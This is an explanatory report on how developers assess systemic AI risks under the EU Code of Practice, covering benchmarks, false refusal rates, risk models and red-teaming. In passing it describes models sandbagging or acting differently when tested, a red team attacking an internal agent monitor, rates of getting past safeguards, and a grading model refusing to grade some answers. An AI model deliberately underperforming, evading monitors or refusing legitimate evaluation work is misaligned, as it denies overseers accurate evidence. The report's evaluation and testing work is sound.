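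A percentage is more useful to a regulator than a word like "moderate", because later events can show that the percentage was badly wrong, while two companies can both write "moderate" and have in mind harms that differ a thousandfold. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring each company to explain, in its report to the AI Office, its assumptions about how people will use the model. The company must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities.

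For most risks, developers must also estimate when they will have a model more dangerous than any they have built so far. They may use surveys and joint forecasts with other companies to make these estimates.

### Which safeguards experts expect to work

While the EU was preparing the Code, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked specialists which measures would reduce systemic risks. They approached 303 people, chosen for their publications, professional roles or conference work, or because colleagues recommended them, and 76 completed the survey in August 2024. Their fields were AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, CBRN risks, and discrimination.

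The researchers drew up a list of 27 measures from the literature and refined it at a workshop. For each measure, the experts rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that it would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN harm, and harmful bias. They could also mark a measure as not yet technically feasible. Finally, each expert chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

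Eight measures did well on both questions. The table gives the lowest and highest share of experts who agreed, across the four risks.

| Measure | Agreement that it reduces the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
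| Outside review of how a company tests | 63–83% |
| Internal controls such as board risk committees | 59–79% |
| Red lines set by a third party | 51–78% |
| Filtering what goes into and comes out of the model | 51–84% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts included independent audits in the combined list, making them the most popular choice. Support for whistleblower protection hardly depended on the risk, but support for filtering varied by 33 percentage points, probably because a filter can detect a dangerous genetic sequence more easily than a bias spread over thousands of ordinary answers.

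In their comments, the experts thought emergency drills suited sudden crises better than slow damage to democracy. They also doubted that "unlearning", which removes particular knowledge from a trained model, could deal with bias, because the relevant knowledge is too entangled with the model's other knowledge. Some warned that even audits might miss risks that develop slowly. These doubts matter for harmful content because much of it does its damage slowly.

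The percentages show how many experts expect a benefit, not how large they expect it to be, so 91% could agree that a measure would help even if each thought it would cut a risk by only a tenth. Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. Several experts objected that these were big assumptions. To test effectiveness, researchers would have to compare incident rates before and after companies adopted a measure, or test the same model with and without it.

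The sample may also have tilted the results towards outside scrutiny. People from industry, who would have to make the measures work, were 17% of those approached but only 8% of respondents. The survey is a reasonable guide to which safeguards to test first, but a developer can't use it to claim that a safeguard has made a risk acceptable.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

In a newer and larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about the risks themselves, in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This lets experts learn from one another without deferring to the most senior person.

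The study covered 24 risks, and the experts rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years. The catastrophic level covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

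On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21% if companies and governments take no additional measures. The estimate was 12.8% for false information that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently, and at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures, the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%, but every risk remained at 5% or more.

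These numbers are strikingly high, and there are good reasons not to take them literally. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief and note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. Some participants had also put themselves forward, and people who worry about AI are more likely to do that. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for far worse events, such as 800 million deaths, so they don't show whether the survey's estimates are too high. The researchers say their results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, but a difference of that size could still justify a very different policy.

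The same percentage can also refer to different events. One expert may have been thinking of a million deaths and another of $100 billion in losses, which is a much lower threshold. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion falls between "severe" and "catastrophic".

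A developer also cannot use the drop from 21% to 12% to estimate the effect of a particular safeguard, because the researchers deliberately left "pragmatic" countermeasures undefined. The developer would need to know which step towards the harm the safeguard makes harder, and by how much.

### From a scenario to a number

A quantitative risk model breaks a scenario into parts that people can estimate separately. In its simplest form:

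expected yearly damage = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim €2 million. The expected damage is 1,000 × 0.01 × €2 million, or €20 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 1.5%, the expected damage rises to €30 million. The developer would attribute the additional €10 million to its model.

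The next table changes only the success rate with the model and leaves everything else as it was.

| Success rate with the model | Expected yearly damage | Increase due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | €22 million | €2 million |
| 1.5% | €30 million | €10 million |
| 3% | €60 million | €40 million |

The estimated increase varies by a factor of 20, although all three success rates are low and an expert could easily mistake one for another. Real data would not quickly show which rate is right either. In 1,000 attempts, a rate of 1% produces about 10 successes and a rate of 1.5% about 15, a difference that chance alone often causes. Controlled experiments with people can help estimate the success rate, but they provide little evidence about how many criminals will try.

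An average can also hide rare disasters. If one success in a thousand cost €2 billion instead of €2 million, the average damage per success would roughly double, and so would the total. But at 15 successes a year, such a disaster would happen about once in 67 years, so a developer relying on a few years of records would probably leave it out.

### A published model of ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind, built for SaferAI, a French non-profit. One covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their systems and demand a ransom. The researchers first estimated the damage such groups would do without useful help from AI.

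| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, which is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, such as getting into the network, moving through it and encrypting the files. With 10 groups each making 200 attempts a year, and about $0.8 million per successful attempt, the expected total is $102 million a year.

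Some of the inputs are little more than guesses. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues started from about 700 criminal "affiliates", who carry out attacks with ransomware rented from others. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right size, that 40% of those attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws, which leaves about ten groups. Their sources disagreed about how many groups both steal and encrypt data, and they chose 40% because it was the easiest figure to use. The total would be about $10 million with one group instead of ten, and about $410 million with 40.

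They checked the result against other evidence. The model implies ransom payments of about $20 million a year to these ten groups. If all ransomware criminals earned at the same rate, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, which is not far from a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This comparison makes a gross error less likely, but it tests only the ransom payments, which are the smaller part of the damage.

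The researchers then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the inputs would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular hacking tasks. The experts gave a best guess and a range for each input, discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. A computer drew random values from these ranges many times to produce a distribution of possible damage. The work is slow, since each expert had to make about 50 estimates for this one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

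In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models available in October 2025 increased the expected damage. The largest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs. AI models able to solve all the hacking tasks increased the damage further. In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage fell. Claude estimated that current AI tools would hinder these attackers in some respects, and small reductions in several inputs multiplied into a large one. Part of the fall may come from the method, because Claude tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered some averages.

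The ransomware scenario for smaller companies is the only one that both human experts and Claude assessed. They largely agreed on the chances of success but not on quantities such as the number of attackers, and the experts' estimates of the total increase were sometimes more than ten times Claude's. The experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of the figure for attackers without it, perhaps after overlooking the starting value.

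Two simplifications probably make the estimates too high. The risk model leaves out any improvement in companies' defences, and it assumes that attackers can use an AI model without restrictions. To estimate the risk with its safeguards in place, a developer would have to include the chance that an attacker gets past them, as Murray and colleagues suggest. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

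Even so, a model like this is more useful than a single percentage from a survey. A critic who thinks the 40% estimate is too low can raise it and see how much the total changes. An expert's survey answer, such as a 21% chance of catastrophe, usually comes without component estimates to check.

### Why harmful content fits badly

For simplicity, Murray and colleagues count only economic damage and exclude psychological and reputational harm. This is defensible for ransomware, but it would leave out most of the harm from fake intimate images.

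A developer could try to put a price on that harm. Suppose people use a model to make a million such images a year. At €100 per image the damage is €100 million, and at €10,000 it is €10 billion. Almost every attempt succeeds and the number of images is fixed, so the result depends entirely on a price that has no agreed basis. The harm also differs greatly between victims. An image that nobody else sees may do little damage, while one that spreads through a school may affect a child for years.

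Scales that don't measure harm in money also have problems. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the levels for toxic content run from minor profanity, through harassment and incitement affecting thousands of people, to a "global breakdown of truth and trust". It is unclear where a million people each humiliated by a fake image would fit on this scale. One expert thought catastrophe from toxic content alone was unlikely within five years, while another pointed out that such content had already led to deaths and harmed children. They can both be right, because a lot of serious harm can build up without any single catastrophe.

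The study also has no single figure for harmful content. It puts child sexual abuse material under toxic content and sexual images made to humiliate someone under fraud and scams, and it divides falsehoods by whether they were intentional. Adding up the figures would not help, because the categories overlap and one event could be counted several times.

Loss of trust is even harder to model. A ransomware attack either succeeds or fails, but it is unclear what would count as success for one false story. Readers might believe it, change their vote, or become more doubtful of everything they read, including true reports. Polls can show that trust in the news is falling, but they can't easily separate the effect of one company's model from that of other models, social media or politicians. The damage may also depend on the total amount of false content in circulation, in which case it can't be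 calculated by adding up the harm from each story. The scale used by Saeri and colleagues puts a global breakdown of trust at the same level as a million deaths, though they acknowledge that such outcomes may not be equivalent.

The Code does not require developers to express harm in euros. For intimate images, a company could report how many people its model is likely to affect, how many of them are children, how realistic the images are and how long they stay online. It could also ask victims and support organisations how serious the effects are, the kind of consultation Measure 3.1 suggests. If it then calls the risk "moderate", it should say in advance how many victims would make it "critical", so that the AI Office can compare the label with complaints received after release.

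## Benchmarks and other automated tests

Risk estimates depend partly on how often a model helps with harmful requests. Developers can measure this by sending the model thousands of such requests and grading its answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that lets developers run the same test on many models. Testing is almost entirely automated, so a company can repeat it whenever it changes the model.

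Neither the AI Act nor the Code names particular benchmarks, so developers choose their own.

### How a harmful-content test works

Test designers write prompts that ask for things a model should not provide, such as a plan for stalking someone. A program sends each prompt to the model and saves the answer. A grader then applies written rules to decide whether the answer is harmful. If 30 of 1,000 answers are harmful, the rate of harmful answers is 3%.

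A person can grade the answers, but grading 12,000 of them at one a minute would take 200 hours. Most large tests therefore use a second language model as the grader, and people check a sample of its decisions.

Prompts and grading rules can affect a test score more than the choice of model does. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) scored models on two public tests of requests for help with weapons. In HarmBench, a model fails if it walks the user through the task, even if it adds a warning. SOSBench uses requests specific enough to be of practical use, and a model fails if its answer leaves the user more capable than general knowledge would. Google's models scored 97.2 out of 100 on HarmBench and 24.6 on SOSBench, while xAI's scored 95.5 and 35.4. A company that published only its HarmBench result would look far safer than one that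 published both.

### Harmless requests

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, but it is useless. Good tests therefore also include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The false refusal rate is the share of these prompts that the model refuses. It has to be read together with the rate of harmful answers, because a model that answers everything has a false refusal rate of zero.

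*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models on five benchmarks, one of which, XSTest, is a set of this kind. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that also scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Emmerson and colleagues' results for cybersecurity show how closely the two can be linked. In the table, a higher score in the first column means a developer's models gave less help with attacks, and a higher score in the second means they answered more legitimate security questions. Both scores are based on a model's worst response across several versions of each item.

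| Developer | Withholding help with attacks | Answering legitimate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.3 | 54.6 |
| xAI | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenAI | 67.9 | 66.3 |
| Z.ai | 61.1 | 75.8 |
| Google | 52.3 | 76.3 |
| Alibaba | 47.8 | 85.0 |
| Meta | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| DeepSeek | 23.5 | 90.6 |
| Mistral | 10.2 | 98.8 |

Anthropic has the best score in the first column and the worst in the second, and Mistral has the reverse. Most of the other developers fall in between, which suggests that the first column partly measures general caution. xAI's models are the exception, as they withheld almost as much help as Anthropic's but answered far more of the legitimate questions. A developer can therefore improve one score without giving up as much of the other.

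Small changes in the false refusal rate can affect many people, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it answers 2% of the harmful requests and refuses 1% of the harmless ones, it gives 20 harmful answers and wrongly refuses 9,990 requests. A stricter version that answers 1% of the harmful requests and refuses 2% of the harmless ones would give 10 fewer harmful answers but wrongly refuse another 9,990 requests. That may be worthwhile if the 10 answers would have helped someone make a pathogen, but may not be if they would have contained insults. Developers can't use a benchmark's false refusal rate in this calculation, because benchmark designers choose harmless prompts that are unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones.

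### A standard benchmark and its grades

AILuminate is one of the most widely supported tests for harmful content. MLCommons, an industry consortium, developed it with people from universities and companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covers 12 hazard categories in three groups.

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, weapons of mass destruction |
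| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy violations, intellectual property violations |
| Contextual | Sexual content, specialised advice |

The contextual hazards are acceptable in some products but not others. The specialised advice category includes information about when, where and how to vote, but no category covers political falsehoods in general. The categories match the harmful content in the Code's examples better than they match the four specified risks, since only the weapons category corresponds directly to one of those risks.

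For each language, MLCommons has written 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 hidden ones for the official test. Several grading models tuned by MLCommons judge the answers together. The grade compares the model's rate of harmful answers with that of a reference system. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference system is based on two accessible models. The last column below shows what the grades would mean if the reference system gave harmful answers 2% of the time, a figure invented for illustration.

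| Grade | Rate of harmful answers | With a 2% reference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Above 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 3–6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 1–3% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference | Below 1% |
| Excellent | Below 0.1%, whatever the reference | Below 0.1% |

In this example, a "good" model would give between 120 and 360 harmful answers to the 12,000 hidden prompts. The grade helps a developer judge whether its model is worse than models anyone can already obtain, which is close to the legal question of specificity. The developer can't use it to determine whether the risk is acceptable. A rate also gives every harmful answer the same weight, whether it contains a slur or a workable plan for a murder.

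Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large among the systems graded "very good", together with three smaller models that MLCommons tested without external filters. All of these systems date from 2024, so the published grades lag well behind the models now on the market. On HELM Safety, most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, a range too narrow to distinguish them well.

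Harder tests still show differences between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attempt to bypass a model's safeguards obtains help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, the rate was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Developers rarely publish comparable results. Stanford HAI checked which results developers had reported for seven well-known models on nine benchmarks for safety and related properties, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two. Companies also run internal tests, but outsiders can't use those to compare different companies' models.

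### General benchmarks and the Code's lists

Almost all leading developers report results on tests of general ability. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) investigated how much these tests reveal about the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each of 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the listed capabilities and propensities it tested. To check these labels, they compared them with experts' labels for 597 questions. Agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

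On average, 61.6% of each benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. A question can count towards several categories, so the shares don't add up to 100%. Only 31 questions tested offensive cyber capabilities, 17 tested CBRN capabilities and 5 tested autonomy. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or automate AI research.

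These zeros are less alarming than they look because 59% of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, and most of the other benchmarks also test reasoning, common sense or factual knowledge. Prandi and colleagues did not include specialised tests such as HarmBench, or SecureBio, a biosecurity test that their own survey of company documents found OpenAI and Anthropic had used. The study shows that general exams are a poor test for dangerous capabilities, but it did not measure how well specialised tests cover them.

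The large numbers also need careful interpretation. Prandi and colleagues counted 88,648 MMLU questions as tests of hallucination, because a model that answers a factual question wrongly has stated something false. For most of these questions, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model invents facts or just hasn't learned the answer. They also concluded that 88.2% of the questions were relevant to harmful manipulation, but that figure includes questions on hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

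The study also covered only 13 of the 14 capabilities listed in the final Code. It did not include the capability to cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights, which is the one most relevant to fake intimate images.

### The Systemic Risk Index

Emmerson and colleagues built their Systemic Risk Index, published in September 2026, from more specialised tests. They chose 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, grouped them by the Code's four specified risks, and tested 18 models on them.

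The researchers first gave each model the original items, but left those results out of the final score in case the models had seen the items in training. They then changed each item in four ways: paraphrasing it, making its language more formal or more casual, framing the request differently, and asking the model to reconsider its first answer. Finally, a language model built a realistic scenario around each item, with a job for the tested model, background documents and a user under pressure. Two other models graded most of the answers.

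The researchers reported two scores for each model. The average uses all the changed versions of an item, and the worst case uses only the version on which the model did worst. The table shows seven of the 18 models, and higher scores mean greater safety.

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 73.7 | 53.3 |
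| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3 | 30.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

For all 18 models, the worst-case score was 14 to 37 points below the average. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.7 Flash had nearly the same average, but Llama's worst-case score was more than 13 points lower. Compared with the original items, realistic scenarios raised Claude Sonnet 5's safety score from 86 to 91 but lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 72 to 52.

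Users of the index can also choose how much a model's general capability should count. The formula is:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's capability on a scale from 0 to 100, and *w* is the weight the user gives to capability. If *s* is 80 and *c* is 60, a weight of 0 counts only safety and gives a score of 80, while a weight of 1 counts only capability and gives 40. A weight of 0.5 gives the square root of 80 × 40, or about 57.

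The idea behind the formula is reasonable, since a harmful answer from a more capable model may be more useful to an attacker. But a model with a safety score of 40 and a capability of 20 also scores 57. One model is capable and usually refuses, while the other is weak and often complies, so they may need quite different safeguards. The formula also uses a general measure of capability, so a model loses points for being good at mathematics even if it has no knowledge of weapons. The data don't determine the right weight, so Emmerson and colleagues let users set it.

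The scores for the four risk categories vary in quality. The loss-of-control score comes from a single set of forced-choice questions, such as whether the model wants power or would side with other AI systems. A model's answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of what it would do with access to a company's computers. The manipulation score gives equal weight to 11 tests. Some are close to the Code's definition, such as one that asks the model to persuade people for an unethical purpose. Others measure how favourably the model rates political leaders or whom it names as a country's role models, which reveals little about its ability to mislead large populations.

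### Average or worst case

Suppose a model receives the same harmful request worded five ways. It refuses four times, scoring 100 each time, and complies once, scoring 0. Its average score is 80 and its worst-case score is 0.

A model's worst result across different wordings of a request is usually a better guide to deliberate misuse than its average result, because someone who wants instructions for an attack can keep rewording the request and needs only one useful answer. The average is more informative about unintended harm. If a voter asks once where to vote, the chance of a wrong answer depends on how often the model makes mistakes across ordinary wordings of the question.

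Worst-case scores also fall as testers try more wordings. If a model has an independent 5% chance of failing on each wording, it will fail at least once on 23% of items with five wordings each and on 64% of items with 20. Developers can therefore compare their models' worst-case scores only if they used the same number and kinds of wordings. A low score does not by itself show that a model is erratic.

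Taking the worst result for each item also makes grading errors more likely to count. If the grader wrongly marks 2% of safe answers as harmful, about 10% of items with five safe answers will have at least one answer marked harmful. Rewording can also change the request. Emmerson and colleagues asked a person to compare 96 changed items with the originals, and the harm was the same in 83% of them, but in only 67% of those about manipulation. Some of the 14 to 37 points may therefore come from the method, although these checks are too small to show how much.

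### How far to trust a score

Appendix 3 of the Code, as reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is as accurate as possible in the test setting, and external validity means the result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside that setting. A test is reproducible if other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

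Contamination threatens a benchmark's internal validity. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may learn to refuse those prompts without becoming safer in general. MLCommons and Gray Swan therefore keep test items private. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes discarding a benchmark's result once contamination reaches a set level.

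The Systemic Risk Index provides some evidence that models had not just memorised the original wordings. If they had, their scores should have fallen sharply on the four simple variations, but the average changed by less than four points for every model, and for some it rose. Rewording would not reveal whether a model had learned to refuse a benchmark's particular topics.

Graders' errors matter most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 answers are harmful. A grader that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the safe answers will flag 288 in total, giving a measured rate of 2.9% when the true rate is 1%. Emmerson and colleagues found that their grading models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other (kappas of 0.78 and 0.79, compared with 0.82). But the human check covered fewer than 100 answers, and agreement was lower for manipulation. One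 of the grading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to grade 12 of the sampled answers.

Chance adds further error. A model that gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts could still have a true rate of about 3%. With 12 harmful answers to 12,000 prompts, the measured rate is 0.1%, and the true rate is probably between 0.05% and 0.17%. Raza and colleagues want every score to come with such a range. The range accounts only for chance in the selection of similar prompts, not for requests that nobody thought to include, and MLCommons warns that the space of possible prompts is infinite.

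External validity is harder to achieve, because the tests cover only a small part of what people do with models. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the AILuminate safety test exists in English, French and Chinese, while the EU has 24 official languages. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost nearly half their accuracy on a common-sense test when the questions were in a Slovenian dialect. This result is a reason to doubt that refusals learned mainly in English work equally well in every language, although the test did not measure safety.

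The gap is just as wide for images. The AILuminate family contains 59,624 prompts and 477 images, which are part of the questions. MLCommons is still developing tests in which a model produces images. A model could therefore earn an excellent grade and still make fake intimate pictures of real people on request. AILuminate's safety test also limits each conversation to one question and one answer, so it can't detect harm that builds up over a long conversation, such as gradual manipulation.

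Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in use. The statistical check in Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues' *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) detects only naive forms of deliberate underperformance.

Running more benchmarks does not necessarily produce more evidence. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, using a method that examiners developed for school tests. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. A company that reports eight good scores may therefore have shown the same kind of caution several times. The researchers also found that about ten questions were enough for several benchmarks when a program chose each question based on the model's earlier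 answers. This cut the cost by 97–99% and could help a small regulator check companies' figures.

Keeping prompts secret is the best defence against contamination, but it prevents outsiders from repeating a test. Outsiders also can't add a test's results to a model's record if the testers hide the model's name, as MLCommons does in its draft test of resistance to attack. As a partial solution, the Code suggests that companies securely give the AI Office their test data, code and methods. The office could then repeat a test without making the prompts public. It would also need to know that it was testing the same model, since a company can change the model behind an online service without telling users. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' method can detect such changes from the model's answers alone.

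## Adversarial testing and outside evaluators

When a model refuses a request, people who want to misuse it change the request and try again, perhaps with better tools. Unlike a benchmark with fixed questions, adversarial testing, which developers usually call red-teaming, imitates this behaviour. People or programs search for ways to make a model do harm and use each failed attempt to plan the next one.

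Adversarial testing can uncover failures that no benchmark designer thought of, but its results are harder to compare because they depend on the testers as well as the model. A skilled team with a month may find failures in a model that a less skilled team judged safe after two days.

### From scope to report

Suppose a company fears that criminals will use its new model to break into the networks of medium-sized businesses. Before testing starts, the company and the testers agree on what counts as a failure. They might count working code that gets into a realistic copy of such a network, but not general explanations of how break-ins happen. If they waited until after testing to decide, the company would be tempted to dismiss awkward results as harmless.

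The testers then work on both the version of the model that customers will use and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The second is often a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. In Appendix 3.4 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues say test teams should get access to such a version where appropriate.

Tests of the helpful-only version show what the model can do, and tests of the customer version show how much of that ability an attacker can reach. If the helpful-only version can't break into the network, the safeguards have little to prevent. If it can, the case for release depends on the safeguards, and Appendix 3.3 requires the company to test them more thoroughly the more it relies on them. A company that tested only the customer version could not tell whether the model was unable to do a task or was refusing to do it, and someone who stole the model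 could train it to stop refusing.

Next, specialists check whether the apparent failures are real, since code that looks dangerous may not run. The company fixes the weaknesses, and the testers try again. They should use new approaches as well as the old ones, because a fix may block only the exact attempt that revealed the problem.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends that evaluators' reports describe each test separately, state how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities, and estimate the uncertainty of the results. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether the evaluators found no problems because the model is safe or because they didn't search thoroughly enough.

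### Drawing out a model's full ability

Elicitation means bringing out everything a model can do, so that a test does not understate its abilities. Testers can give the model more time to reason and more attempts, connect it to tools, or write software that helps it plan long tasks. They can also train it further on the task.

These choices can greatly change a result. If a model writes a working attack in 10% of attempts, a test with one attempt per task will show a success rate of 10%. Someone who can check whether the code works will keep trying, and with ten independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 65%.

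Appendix 3.2 requires developers to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. Testers must match both the skill of the misusers in the company's risk scenarios and the way the model is likely to be used. For example, if the company plans to sell the model as an agent with a web browser, testers must give it a browser too. They must also consider how customers use similar models, unless the company can rule out that its own model will be used that way.

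The methods must also reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Further training on the task is a partial check because it can bring out an ability the model was withholding.

Even good elicitation goes out of date as methods improve. In an early account of its work, AISI listed new agent software and new ways of drawing out abilities among the reasons to test a model again after release. A company that tests only before launch measures what attackers could do with the methods available at the time. Evaluators also differ in how much effort they put into elicitation, and AISI has since published guidance for outside evaluators, agreed with other institutes, on improving elicitation step by step and keeping results comparable.

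### What testers have found

The effort experts need to get past a safeguard is one of the more informative measures of its strength. In December 2025 the British institute reported that its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they had examined, but that this was becoming harder for some models. For biological misuse, they needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. A safeguard that takes experts seven hours to get past will stop most casual users but not a determined group with a few weeks to spend, and it gives no protection once someone publishes a working method.

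Failure rates also depend on how many attempts an attacker can make. Gray Swan's rates for help with chemical weapons, 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, are for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be about 95% for Gemini and 51% for GPT. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only illustrations, but a large relative gap between two models after one attempt can shrink considerably after many.

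Red teams can also attack the systems a company uses to monitor its own models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Anthropic in March 2026. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. Since one person found these in three weeks, the company's own testing had probably missed vulnerabilities that were easy to find. The trial covered only some of the monitors, so it does not show how often the whole system fails.

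### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. At 95% confidence, the testers can therefore rule out only success rates above about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit.

| Independent attempts without a failure | Highest success rate still plausible |
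|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A 1% failure rate may be tolerable for insults, but if 1,000 people each asked once for help with a weapon, about ten would get it. Testers can easily miss lower rates. If the true rate were 0.5%, they would see no failures in 300 attempts about 22% of the time, while someone who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

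Attempts in a real campaign are rarely independent. Testers might take 30 ideas and write each in ten ways. If the ten versions of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts provide little more information than 30 independent ones would, and the true success rate could be over 9%.

A larger problem is that attackers look for whatever the testers missed and copy one another, so their attempts are not a random sample from the testers' list. A method that nobody on the red team tried might work nearly every time, and the 300 failed attempts would provide almost no evidence about it.

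A clean result therefore shows only that a team with certain skills, tools and time did not find a way past the safeguard. The company can compare those resources with what the attackers in its scenarios could have. A failure is stronger evidence, since a single reproducible one proves that the safeguard can fail. But the number of failures a red team finds does not show how often ordinary users will encounter them, because the testers were looking for them.

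### Material that testers may not produce

Red-teaming normally succeeds when the model produces the forbidden output. In the UK and many other countries, however, it is a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse images, even computer-generated ones, and good intentions are not generally a defence. A tester who got a model to produce such images would therefore risk prosecution.

Developers therefore rely on indirect tests. They can compare training images with lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images and remove any matches. They can send written requests with image generation switched off and record only whether the model or its filters refuse. They can also test related abilities where that is lawful, such as whether the model makes sexual images of adults.

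Each of these tests leaves a gap. Fingerprints match only images someone has already catalogued, and a model may produce content that was never in its training data. A refusal shows that the safeguards blocked that request, but not what the model would have produced if they had failed. An image model that makes no sexual images of adults is probably safer, but many developers sell models that do. Above all, testers can't try a version without safeguards to see what it can produce, as they would when testing for cyberattacks.

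In November 2025 the British government proposed a solution in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate abuse images. It also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The law would protect only authorised testers who follow the ministers' conditions, and only from prosecution in Britain. A developer in California would still have to follow American law, and a developer in the EU would have to follow the law of each country where it tests.

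### What the Code gives outside evaluators

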